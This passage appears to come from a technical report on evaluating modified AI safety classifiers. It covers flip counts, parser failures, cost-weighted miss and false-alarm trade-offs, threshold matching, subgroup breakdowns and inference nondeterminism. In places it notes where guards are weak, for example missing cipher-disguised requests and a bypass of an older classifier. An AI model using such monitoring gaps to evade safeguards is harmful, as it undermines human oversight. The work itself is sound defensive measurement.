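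Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, noticed this problem and added a second score, the share of the modified model's errors that the original also made:

error compatibility = items that both models get wrong / items that the modified model gets wrong.

In the example, both models miss the same 80 harmful items and wrongly flag the same 90 harmless ones. The modified model makes 280 errors in total, so error compatibility is 170 / 280 = 61%, and the other 39% of its errors are new. New errors matter to anyone who has built software around the guard, because that software may compensate only for the old ones. Some new errors appear even without an intended change. When Srivastava and colleagues retrained a simple credit-risk classifier on the same data with a different random seed, the original score averaged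 94.5% and error compatibility 78.3%.

### Why these scores cannot detect a weaker guard

A new miss and a new false alarm each add one negative flip, so they affect the negative flip rate and both compatibility scores equally. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of error in malware detection, where a negative flip may be a legitimate program that the new version blocks or a virus that it lets through. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026), which studies systems that check identity by voice, uses "harmful flip" for any change from a correct decision to an incorrect one. A reader could easily think the term counts only harmful items that were let through.

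The next table keeps the example's 20 recovered catches and 90 cleared false alarms but divides the 110 negative flips differently.

| New misses | New false alarms | Miss rate after the change | False-alarm rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 8% | 2.2% |
| 60 | 50 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 110 | 0 | 19% | 1.0% |

All three models have 97.2% accuracy, 2.2% churn, a negative flip rate of 1.1%, a compatibility score of 98.9% and an error compatibility of 61%. The first model catches more harmful items than the original, and the third misses almost twice as many as the original.

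The compatibility score also depends mostly on the more common class. Of the 9,720 items that the original model gets right, 8,820 are harmless. A modified model that labelled everything safe would get all 8,820 right and score 90.7%, but it would catch no harmful items.

Calculating the score separately for each class solves both problems. The modified model keeps 840 of the original's 900 catches, or 93.3%, and 8,770 of its 8,820 correct passes, or 99.4%. The overall 98.9% is an average of these two figures, with almost ten times as much weight on the harmless items.

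Separate scores still depend on the choice of threshold. According to *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023), a badly chosen threshold can give a poor compatibility score to a model that separates the classes well. The paper argues for a measure based directly on the risk estimates. Such a measure could show that a guard's lean toward safe comes from a general fall in its scores, which a lower threshold might correct. The four counts would still be needed, because users experience the guard's verdicts at the threshold in use.

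### Outputs with no readable verdict

So far, every output has been either safe or unsafe. But many guards are language models that write their verdict as text, which a small program called a parser has to turn into one of the two labels, and sometimes the text contains no clear verdict. *ThinkGuard* (2025) gives examples from several guards, including one that appended repeated, erroneous "safe" labels to its answer and another that sometimes only repeated "unsafe".

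Models differ widely in how often they give unreadable answers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) used language models to sort 38,377 scanned documents into sixteen categories. gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable answer for 9 documents, while Mistral 7B did so for 2,771, or 7.2%. A modified guard may also follow the required format less reliably than the original, since fine-tuning or rounding can change how it words its answers as well as which answers it gives.

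Parsers often assign these outputs to a class even though nobody decided they should. A program that searches for the word "unsafe" and otherwise records "safe" will count every garbled answer as safe. One that treats anything other than a clean "safe" as a block will count them all as unsafe. The following table shows how this can affect the direction of the flips for another invented pair of guards, again on 10,000 items.

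| | Modified: safe | Modified: unsafe | Modified: unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: safe | 8,800 | 70 | 50 |
| Original: unsafe | 70 | 930 | 50 |
| Original: unreadable | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Where both verdicts are readable, there are 70 flips each way. If the parser counts unreadable outputs as safe, the 50 items in the middle row's last cell become toward-safe flips and the 10 in the bottom row's middle cell become toward-unsafe flips, for totals of 120 toward safe and 80 toward unsafe. If the parser counts unreadable outputs as unsafe, the totals are reversed. Neither imbalance reflects a change in how the guard judges messages.

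If a classifier's output changes from "unsafe" to unreadable on 50 of the 1,000 harmful items in a test set, counting those 50 outputs as safe adds five percentage points to the measured miss rate.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, give a general formula for this kind of mistake. They apply it to detecting whether a chat model refused a request, but it works equally well for a parser. Let f be the share of items on which a guard's verdict is really unsafe, s the share of its unsafe verdicts that the parser reads as unsafe, and c the share of its safe verdicts that the parser reads as safe. With o for the original and m for the modified model,

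measured change in flag rate = (sₒ + cₒ − 1)(fₘ − fₒ) + (sₘ − sₒ)fₘ − (cₘ − cₒ)(1 − fₘ).

The first term is the real change, shrunk by the parser's errors. It keeps the right sign as long as the parser does better than chance. The other two terms are zero if the parser is equally reliable for both models. Otherwise, they can create or reverse an effect. Suppose both guards flag 10% of items, and the parser correctly reads all of the original's unsafe verdicts but only 90% of the modified model's, recording the rest as safe. The measured flag rate then changes by (0.9 − 1) × 10% = −1 percentage point, which amounts to 100 false toward-safe flips on 10,000 items.

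Small formatting details can cause this. Abbas and colleagues found that one family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that their list of refusal phrases did not match. Other refusals began after a long preamble, beyond the 200 characters the program searched. In a sample of responses that deliberately included both problems, the program detected only 33% of the refusals human annotators identified, and 80% after the researchers corrected it.

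A parser can also misread clear answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT" and therefore read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The researchers noticed the error because a small model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly. A program that searches for "safe" before "unsafe" would likewise record a guard as passing everything.

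Reading the model's probabilities for the two labels avoids parsing text, but it carries a similar risk. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports a block rate of zero for a guard that blocked almost everything. The guard wrote two line breaks before its verdict, and the researchers had looked for the verdict at the start of the output. They now check that the two labels together hold nearly all the probability at the position where they read the verdict. If not, they treat the result as a format failure.

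### How to report unreadable outputs

The simplest solution is to drop every item with an unreadable output. In the three-by-three table, this would remove 130 items and leave 70 flips in each direction. It would also hide the rise in unreadable outputs from 30 to 110, which is itself a change in behaviour. The dropped items may also be unusual, if a guard is most likely to break its output format on difficult or hostile messages.

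Asking another model to interpret the unclear outputs recovers some verdicts. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), three language models read about 5,200 answers on whether a piece of code was vulnerable, all lacking the required verdict line. They judged 44 to 57% to mean "vulnerable" and 43 to 55% to mean "not vulnerable". Assigning either verdict by default would therefore have been wrong about half the time. For unclear outputs, though, the result depended on which of the three models interpreted them.

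*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes between missing, uninterpretable and intermediate results of medical tests. A missing result was never recorded, an uninterpretable one is unusable, and an intermediate one lies between clearly positive and clearly negative. For a guard, these would correspond to a request that timed out, a garbled answer, and an answer such as "borderline". Only the last contains information about the message, so a report should put it in a separate cell from the others.

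*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against excluding patients with inconclusive results and recommends reporting those results in a separate row. For calculating accuracy, it suggests a harsh rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if not. This stops a test from looking more accurate because it gave no clear result on the hard cases. The rule suits a comparison of two guards less well, because no real guard could follow it. Software that receives an unreadable output has to pass or block the message without knowing which is right.

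The range of possible results is more useful here. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports that a needle test detects between 84.8% and 97.4% of breast cancers, depending on how "suspect" results are treated. A team comparing guards can calculate a similar range by counting unreadable outputs first as safe and then as unsafe. If most flips go in the same direction both times, that direction does not depend on the parser's default. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) excluded the 4.6% of a safety judge's 28,812 verdicts that the parser could not read, then ran a check of this kind and found that the main conclusions held.

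One of the two calculations will usually match what happens in use. If the software around the guard blocks any output it cannot read, an unreadable output stops the message, and the team should count it as unsafe when estimating the effect on users. *GuardReasoner* (2025) uses a similar convention when it tests commercial models as guards, counting a request as harmful if the model rejects it. If the items are labelled, the team can fill in one three-by-three table for harmful items and another for harmless ones, then apply the software's rule to both. The four resulting counts describe what the guard and software did together, and the unreadable cells show how much of the change came from the guard's formatting.

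## Which outcomes should be reported for a safety classifier, whose two errors have different costs?

In the running example, the modified guard misses 40 more harmful items than the original and raises 40 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy is the same. Whether the two changes offset each other in practice depends on how much damage each kind of error does and how much of the guard's traffic is harmful.

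### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A miss lets a harmful request reach the chatbot or a harmful answer reach a user. Most misses probably do little damage, but a few could do a great deal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but feared that someone might use the model to develop a biological weapon.

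A false alarm obstructs someone who has done nothing wrong. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off Fable's classifiers in the week of its release. The software routes flagged requests to a less capable model, so a false alarm there obstructs the user less than a refusal would.

One false alarm is a nuisance, but most guards screen so many harmless messages that even a low false-alarm rate produces many. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. The original guard in the running example, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and flag 19,980 harmless ones. A reviewer would find about 22 false alarms for every harmful message caught.

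Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, argue that classifiers in use need false-alarm rates "often below 1%". Experience at Anthropic suggests the limit can be lower still. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that an earlier version of the company's guard system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which together limited its use. In a trial on production traffic, the new version flagged 0.05%. These figures are shares of all traffic, including any harmful messages, so they are not false-alarm rates. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than the share of traffic that the guard flags.

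Benchmarks for guards often apply a looser standard. *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guards, describes a false-alarm rate of 9.11% as low. On a million mostly harmless messages a day, that rate would produce about 91,000 false alarms. The rate in use may be lower, because benchmark items are probably harder to judge than everyday messages, but a developer would need to measure it on ordinary traffic.

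Either error can make a safety classifier useless. It gives little protection if it misses too much harmful content, and its operators may switch it off if it flags too much harmless content.

### Combining the two errors

Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of messages that are harmful. Multiplying each change in error rate by how often it applies and what it costs gives

change in expected cost per message = p × miss cost × change in miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm cost × change in false-alarm rate.

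In the running example, the miss rate rises from 10% to 14% and the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 1.56%, or by 0.444 percentage points before rounding. On the test set, where 10% of items are harmful, the change is

0.1 × 0.04 × miss cost − 0.9 × 0.00444 × false-alarm cost = 0.004 × (miss cost − false-alarm cost).

The modified guard is therefore worse whenever a miss costs more than a false alarm, as most people would agree it does for most kinds of harm. If only 0.1% of messages are harmful, the first term shrinks to 0.00004 × miss cost, while the second grows slightly to 0.00444 × false-alarm cost. The modified guard is then worse only if a miss costs more than about 111 times as much as a false alarm. On a million messages a day, it would let through 40 more harmful messages and flag 4,440 fewer harmless ones.

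| Share of messages that are harmful | The modified guard is worse if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 false alarms |
| 10% | 1 false alarm |
| 1% | 11 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 111 false alarms |
| 0.01% | 1,111 false alarms |

With the break-even figure, a team only has to judge whether it would accept 111 more false alarms to stop one more harmful message, without giving either error an exact weight. It almost certainly would if the message contained instructions for making a weapon, but probably wouldn't if it were a mild insult.

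Very low prevalence is realistic for some kinds of content. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are "extremely rare", so small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot. According to Platformer, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% express suicidal intent, which is 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The share of messages is probably lower, since those users also write about other things.

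A guard's flag rate is a poor estimate of the prevalence of harmful messages. If 0.1% of messages were harmful, the original guard would flag about 2.1% of all messages, roughly 20 times the true share. Estimating prevalence requires people to label a sample, and the sample must be large if harmful messages are rare.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use the same kind of cost calculation to show that choosing the more accurate model amounts to treating the two errors as equally bad. They give a false alarm a cost of c and a miss a cost of 1 − c. When c is one half, the expected cost is half the error rate, so the more accurate model has the lower expected cost. They consider equal costs unrealistic in most applications, but they surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy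 was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

The costs also determine where the threshold should be. Flores and colleagues show that the best threshold is c if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 20% of the messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful. If a miss is as bad as 111 false alarms, c is 1/112, and the guard should flag any message with more than a 0.9% chance of being harmful. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the costs are equal. The scores have to be calibrated on real traffic, because a guard trained on data in which half the items were harmful will probably overestimate the risk where few are.

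The formula assumes that the error rates measured on the test set also hold in use, but attackers look for messages that get through and then reuse them. It also gives every miss the same cost. To avoid this, a team can calculate the miss term separately for each category of harm, using that category's prevalence and cost, and add the results.

### Why readers need the counts for each class

Two companies might use the same safety classifier, one in a children's homework helper and the other in a chemistry research tool. They could reasonably disagree about whether a modification is an improvement, because their traffic differs and so does how much each kind of error matters to them. Each can judge for itself if the developer reports how many harmful and harmless items the test set contained, and how many of each the classifier got wrong before and after the modification. Readers can't recover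 the two error rates from accuracy alone, because it combines them in the test set's proportions.

Announcements of updated safety classifiers often give figures for only one side of the trade-off between missing harmful requests and flagging harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks a recently reported way around the old one in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but doesn't give a rate. Its later update to the biology classifier cut flagged requests by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the updated classifier still generally responds to harmful requests, but doesn't publish a miss rate.

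Questions like the one about protein suggest that many of the lost flags were false alarms, but without labels a reader can't tell how many were correct. A company may have good reason to withhold detailed miss rates, since they could show attackers where to try first. It could still give them to an outside evaluator.

### How an F1 score can hide a rise in false alarms

Meta's 2024 table for *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, the guard small enough for a phone, is an older example of a report that gives one error rate and a combined score. It compares the compressed guard with Llama Guard 3-1B, a larger guard from the same family, in nine languages. For each language it gives the false-alarm rate and the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that the guard catches:

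F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms).

In German, F1 falls only slightly, from 0.851 to 0.847, while the false-alarm rate more than doubles, from 6% to 13.5%. Both measures improve slightly in English and get much worse in French.

F1 can stay level while false alarms rise if misses fall at the same time. The table doesn't give miss rates, but F1 and the false-alarm rate together determine them once the mix of the test set is known. If there are k harmless items for each harmful one and f is the false-alarm rate, then

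share of harmful items caught = F1 × (1 + k × f) / (2 − F1).

Meta does not state what share of the items in its internal test set were harmful. The last column below shows what the miss rates would be if half were.

| Language | F1 | False-alarm rate | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 → 0.904 | 9.0% → 8.4% | 11.0% → 10.6% |
| French | 0.939 → 0.873 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 10.4% → 17.0% |
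| German | 0.851 → 0.847 | 6.0% → 13.5% | 21.5% → 16.6% |

On this assumption, the compressed guard flags more of both the harmful and the harmless items in German. In French, it misses more harmful items and flags more harmless ones. The German result doesn't depend much on the assumption. At least 27% of the German items must have been harmful, because with a smaller share even a guard that missed nothing could not reach an F1 of 0.847 with so many false alarms. Unless more than 90% were harmful, the compressed guard must have had the lower miss rate.

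Whether the German change is an improvement depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 0.1% of messages are harmful and the implied miss rates hold, the compressed guard raises about 1,500 more false alarms for each additional harmful message it catches. F1, which is level on the balanced test set, would then fall from about 0.025 to 0.012, because it also depends on how many harmless messages the guard could flag. The balanced test score therefore doesn't describe the guard's performance on real traffic, even as measured by F1.

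The paper's introduction is more favourable than its table. According to the introduction, F1 and false-alarm rates are better than Llama Guard 3-1B's in English and in five of the eight other languages. In the table, the false-alarm rate is higher in six of those eight languages and unchanged in Italian and Spanish. F1 is equal or higher in only four, or five if the small drop in German counts as a tie.

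Flip counts would show how many individual verdicts changed in each direction, which these net figures do not. The German false-alarm rate rose by 7.5 points, but the compressed guard could also have cleared some or all of the false alarms that the larger guard raised on 6% of harmless items. New false alarms could therefore affect anywhere from 7.5% to 13.5% of harmless items. In Italian, both guards have an F1 of 0.897 and a false-alarm rate of 11.1%, yet their verdicts could be identical or differ on up to 22.2% of harmless items. That difference would matter greatly to a user who has learned which harmless messages get blocked.

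The table also doesn't show the effect of quantisation alone, because Meta combined it with pruning and distillation. Both of the small guards started from the same general-purpose language model, but Meta fine-tuned them separately, so the compressed one is not a quantised copy of the other. Any of these steps, or differences between the two training runs, could have caused the rise in German. Meta does report that distillation raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of quantisation, it would have had to compare the same trained guard before and after quantisation.

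### Comparing at the deployed threshold and at matched false-alarm rates

The German guard might have become worse at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones, or its scores might have risen overall, so that more messages of both kinds cross the threshold. Two comparisons can show which explanation is right.

The first comparison uses the threshold that the modified guard will have in deployment, so it measures what will happen to users if the team installs the guard as it is. In the running example, it gives the miss rate of 14% and the false-alarm rate of 1.56%.

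The second method resets the modified guard's threshold until its false-alarm rate equals the original's. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used this method in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* to test whether detectors that look for signs of harmful requests in a chatbot's internal activity catch more of them than the chatbot itself refuses. Any detector can catch more by flagging more, so they set each detector's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the chatbot had refused. At those thresholds, detectors that read the chatbot's state just before it replied caught 44% of harmful requests, while the chatbot refused 32%.

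To apply this method to the running example, the team lowers the modified guard's threshold until it flags 180 of the 9,000 harmless items, as the original does. The miss rate can only fall or stay the same, and where it ends up separates the two explanations:

- If it returns to 10%, the modified guard separates harmful from harmless as well as the original at this setting. Its scores had drifted downwards, and a new threshold fixes the problem.
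- If it stays at 14%, the guard has lost some ability to discriminate, and a lower threshold brings more false alarms without any more catches.
- If it falls to 12%, a new threshold recovers half of the loss, and the team has to accept 40 more false alarms to get it.

Two versions of a guard can have the same error rates and still give different verdicts on individual items. If a modification lowered every score but kept the items in the same order, adjusting the threshold to match the error rates would remove every flip. Any flips that remain show that the guard now ranks some items differently. Mishra and colleagues split their detectors' gain into harmful requests that only the detector caught and those that only the refusals caught. A similar split for two versions of a guard separates harmful requests that only the new version catches (recovered catches) from those that only the old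 version catches (new misses).

Accuracy at the default threshold and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate can favour different models. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge safety, then ran it with and without written reasoning before each verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. The model with reasoning also flagged 15.3% of harmless items at that threshold, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. When they raised the threshold to hold false alarms to 1%, the model caught only 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning, against 40.0% without it. Reasoning had pushed scores towards 0 or 1, so wrong verdicts got scores as extreme as correct ones. For example, the score of a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the model reasoned.

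Comparing two safety classifiers at the same false-alarm rate shows which is better only at that rate, since one can be better at 1% and the other at 5%. For a modified classifier, the natural choice is the false-alarm rate at which the original runs in deployment. The team should set the modified classifier's threshold on one set of items and measure its errors on another, because a threshold chosen on the test items will fit chance features of those items.

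Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires many harmless items. With 9,000 of them, a rate of 0.1% means nine false alarms, so a few unusual messages could move the threshold considerably. Ordinary traffic can supply more harmless items. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the systems they compared so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method needs no labels. It matches the systems' flag rates instead of their false-alarm rates, but the two rates are close if few of the conversations are harmful.

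A team that plans to reset the threshold before release should report outcomes at the new threshold. It also needs to report outcomes at the old threshold if customers have hard-coded it in their own software, because their thresholds won't change when the classifier does.

### Breakdowns by category, language and group

An overall miss rate averages over different kinds of harm, so it can change little even when the miss rate for one kind changes a lot. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful items in the running example concern weapons, and the original classifier misses 10 of them. If all 40 additional misses are weapons items, the miss rate for weapons rises from 10% to 50%, while the overall rate rises by the same four points as before.

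False alarms are also concentrated in certain kinds of questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Cunningham and colleagues' system, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in one exam benchmark and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a harder one. A professional chemist would therefore see many more false alarms than a student. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar pattern in an outside test of Claude Fable 5. When questions blocked by its safeguards were counted as failures, its overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

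It is also useful to report misses separately for each method of attack. *TRACE* found that guards did worst on requests disguised with simple codes such as the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet. A modified guard could keep the same overall miss rate but miss many more of these disguised requests.

Hooker and colleagues compared image classifiers before and after compression in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), measuring error, false-alarm and miss rates separately by age and gender. They pruned models to between 30% and 99% sparsity and also tried 8-bit quantisation. Because two training runs can differ by chance, they trained groups of 30 models and looked for images on which the most common answer changed between the compressed and uncompressed groups.

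Later work has not settled how general the problem is. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) cites Hooker and colleagues among those who found that compression consistently increased errors on underrepresented groups, but it also cites studies in which moderate quantisation made models fairer. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that, with suitable pruning and further training, image models could lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased. The effect seems to depend on the compression method, so results from one compressed model are weak evidence about another.

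In their own tests of compressed language models, Wu and colleagues found that the preference for stereotyped answers could shift substantially in opposite directions for different demographic groups while the overall score stayed stable. They measured stereotypes, not safety verdicts, but changes can cancel out in the same way when a guard becomes stricter in one language and more lenient in another.

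Breaking results down by subgroup makes the rates less certain, because each subgroup contains fewer items. With 20 subgroups and a 5% chance of a false finding in each, the chance of at least one false finding is 64% if the tests are independent. A team should therefore name in advance the few subgroups that matter most, and publish the counts for the others without drawing conclusions from them. It also needs to know how many harmful items each subgroup contains, because if a language has only 20, one additional miss raises its miss rate by five percentage points.

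### Choosing the outcomes before the comparison

In the running example, accuracy is unchanged, false alarms are down by 22%, and misses are up by 40%. A team that chooses which of these to emphasize after seeing the results can make the modification look harmless, helpful or dangerous. Naming one primary outcome beforehand removes that choice.

When a team compresses a guard to save money, the best primary outcome is the change in the miss rate at the threshold the modified guard will use in deployment. The team should also set a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, because otherwise a guard that flags everything would score perfectly. If the aim is to reduce false alarms, as in Anthropic's biology update, the primary outcome should be the false-alarm rate, with a ceiling on the miss rate. Expected cost could replace both, but only where the people affected by the decision agree on the costs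 and know the prevalence.

The secondary outcomes help to explain the primary one, or let readers apply it to their own situation.

| Secondary outcome | What it adds |
|---|---|
| New misses, recovered catches, new false alarms and cleared false alarms, with the number of harmful and harmless items | Lets readers use their own costs and prevalence, and shows changes that cancel out |
| Miss rate with the modified guard reset to the original's false-alarm rate | Shows whether a new threshold would repair the damage |
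| Break-even cost ratio at several values of prevalence | Shows for which kinds of traffic the modification is worthwhile |
| Both error rates for the chosen categories, languages and groups | Shows whether the damage falls mainly in one place |
| Unreadable outputs from each guard | Separates changes in format from changes in judgement |

The team should also write down how large a change it will accept. Suppose it had decided to accept the modified guard if the miss rate rose by no more than one percentage point and the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 2%. The guard in the running example would meet the second condition but not the first. The team could then lower the threshold and test the guard again on fresh items, so that it doesn't judge the new threshold on the data used to choose it.

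## How many verdicts change when the model has not been modified?

The running example assumes that each guard always gives the same message the same verdict. In practice, a guard may give different verdicts on two runs with the same weights. When a team compares an original guard with a modified one, these flips look like effects of the modification. The number of flips that occur without any modification is the noise floor, and a team needs to know it before interpreting the 220 flips in the example.

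### How identical weights produce different scores

Most of these flips start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A neural network's score comes from many such sums, and a graphics processor splits each one into parts that it adds in parallel. Anything that changes the split can change the score slightly. Rounding errors are larger in 16-bit formats than in 32-bit ones (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025), and many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

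Servers usually process several requests together in a batch because this is faster. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that batch size varies with the requests that arrive together, and that kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. A guard can therefore score the same message differently at busy and quiet times.

The serving software, or engine, matters for the same reason. Engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp run the same model with different kernels, and the kernel can also vary within one engine. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the widely used transformers library picks one of three implementations of a certain type of layer according to which other packages it can load. The version they used did not report which one it picked.

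Restarting a server can change scores too, although the reason is less clear. Blagojevich and Sunderland saw one vLLM server reproduce its scores exactly, while a second server with the same settings gave raw scores that differed by up to 0.94. For a guard that chooses between two labels, an increase of that size in one label's raw score would raise that label's probability from 50% to 72%.

In some 8-bit software, the other messages in a batch can also affect a score directly, because the software rounds values inside the model to a grid and calculates the grid's spacing from the whole batch. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, changed only the other texts in a batch and found that up to 3.6% of verdicts flipped for classifiers built on GPT-2, an early language model. Setting the spacing in advance removed the effect. Otherwise, messages that other people send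 at the same moment could change whether a guard blocks a user's message.

Padding can change the model's input. Texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software adds empty tokens to the shorter ones (a token is a word or part of a word). The model ignores the empty tokens, but GPT-2 adjusts the input for each real token by an amount it learned for that token's position. If the padding comes before the text, more padding moves every real token to a later position, so the model receives different numbers for the same text.

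### Verdicts that a model writes as text

When a guard writes its verdict as text, random sampling can also flip the verdict. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software either takes the most likely one or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and "safe" 0.1, two runs with random draws disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Always taking the most likely token avoids this.

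Rounding can still change the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a tiny numerical difference can swap two almost equally likely tokens, after which the rest of the text may diverge. Kasa and colleagues had GPT-2 continue three prompts, first with each prompt alone and then in a batch of 32, always choosing the most likely token. In bf16, all three texts diverged within 14 tokens, and at least 91 of the 128 tokens differed. In 32-bit precision, none diverged. This is a very small sample, but the mechanism suggests that guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict are more exposed to rounding differences than guards whose first token is the verdict.

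### Measurements on text classifiers

Kasa and colleagues trained 180 classifiers on five public datasets, including film reviews and news topics, and kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing. When they repeated a run under identical conditions, each classifier's scores were identical to the last bit, so any difference came from the condition they had changed.

| Change in conditions | Average share of verdicts that flipped | Highest share |
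|---|---|---|
| Amount of padding | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| 32-bit numbers to bf16 | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| 32-bit on a graphics processor to 8-bit on an ordinary processor | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |

The middle two rows lower the model's precision, so they are closer to modifications than to noise. The flips behind the padding figure all occurred in the GPT-2 classifiers, where padding changed about 20% of verdicts. The median classifier had none. Qwen3 and ModernBERT, two newer models that use the distance between words instead of fixed positions, each had none in 29,463 comparisons. A current guard with such a design should be safe from this effect if its software handles padding correctly.

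Changing the batch size made almost no difference in 32-bit precision and flipped none of 226,104 verdicts. In bf16, it moved the probabilities for one text by 56.7 percentage points.

These figures count changes in the most likely class, which for a guard with two labels means a threshold of 0.5. Kasa and colleagues also set other thresholds for each class. Moving to bf16 changed the most likely class for about 1% of texts but moved 3.1% across one of those thresholds. A team whose guard flags everything that scores above 0.1 should therefore measure its noise floor at 0.1.

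### Restarts and engine changes compared with quantisation

Blagojevich and Sunderland tested production engines, which Kasa and colleagues did not, and measured quantisation on the same questions. They used Cloudflare's Clef-flash, with 9 billion parameters, and Clef, with 27 billion. Both are decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list, for example to identify which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. The questions were the first 200 from each of 12 public test sets, or 2,400 in total. The original models store their weights in bf16. FP8 and Q8_0 are 8-bit formats, and NVFP4 and Q4_K_M are 4-bit formats.

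| Change | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, original | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, original | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
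| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| Quantisation to Q8_0, within llama.cpp | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| Quantisation to FP8, within vLLM | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| Quantisation to Q4_K_M, within llama.cpp | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| Quantisation to NVFP4, within vLLM | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

Every 4-bit build flipped clearly more verdicts than any other source of flips. The 8-bit builds did so in 29 of 32 comparisons. All three exceptions involve Q8_0, and two of them compare it with the flips caused by restarting NVFP4. That comparison is strict, because NVFP4 ran in vLLM and Q8_0 ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the original model flipped nothing. However, Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted only the original model in llama.cpp, so they did not measure how many verdicts flip when Q8_0 itself is restarted.

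Five predictions were written down before the quantisation results were analysed, and two failed. The first was that FP8 would flip no more answers than restarting the original model. On the 9B model, FP8 flipped 51 answers, while restarting the original flipped none and restarting the FP8 build flipped 5. The second was that changing the engine would flip at least as many answers as 8-bit quantisation. Changing the engine flipped 6 or 8, compared with 21 for Q8_0 and 51 for FP8. Both predictions overestimated the effect of restarts and engine changes relative to 8-bit quantisation. They also failed on the 27B model, although the difference there between the 16 flips from moving to llama.cpp and the 25 from Q8_0 was not statistically significant. The formal predictions covered only the 9B model, so the 27B results are exploratory.

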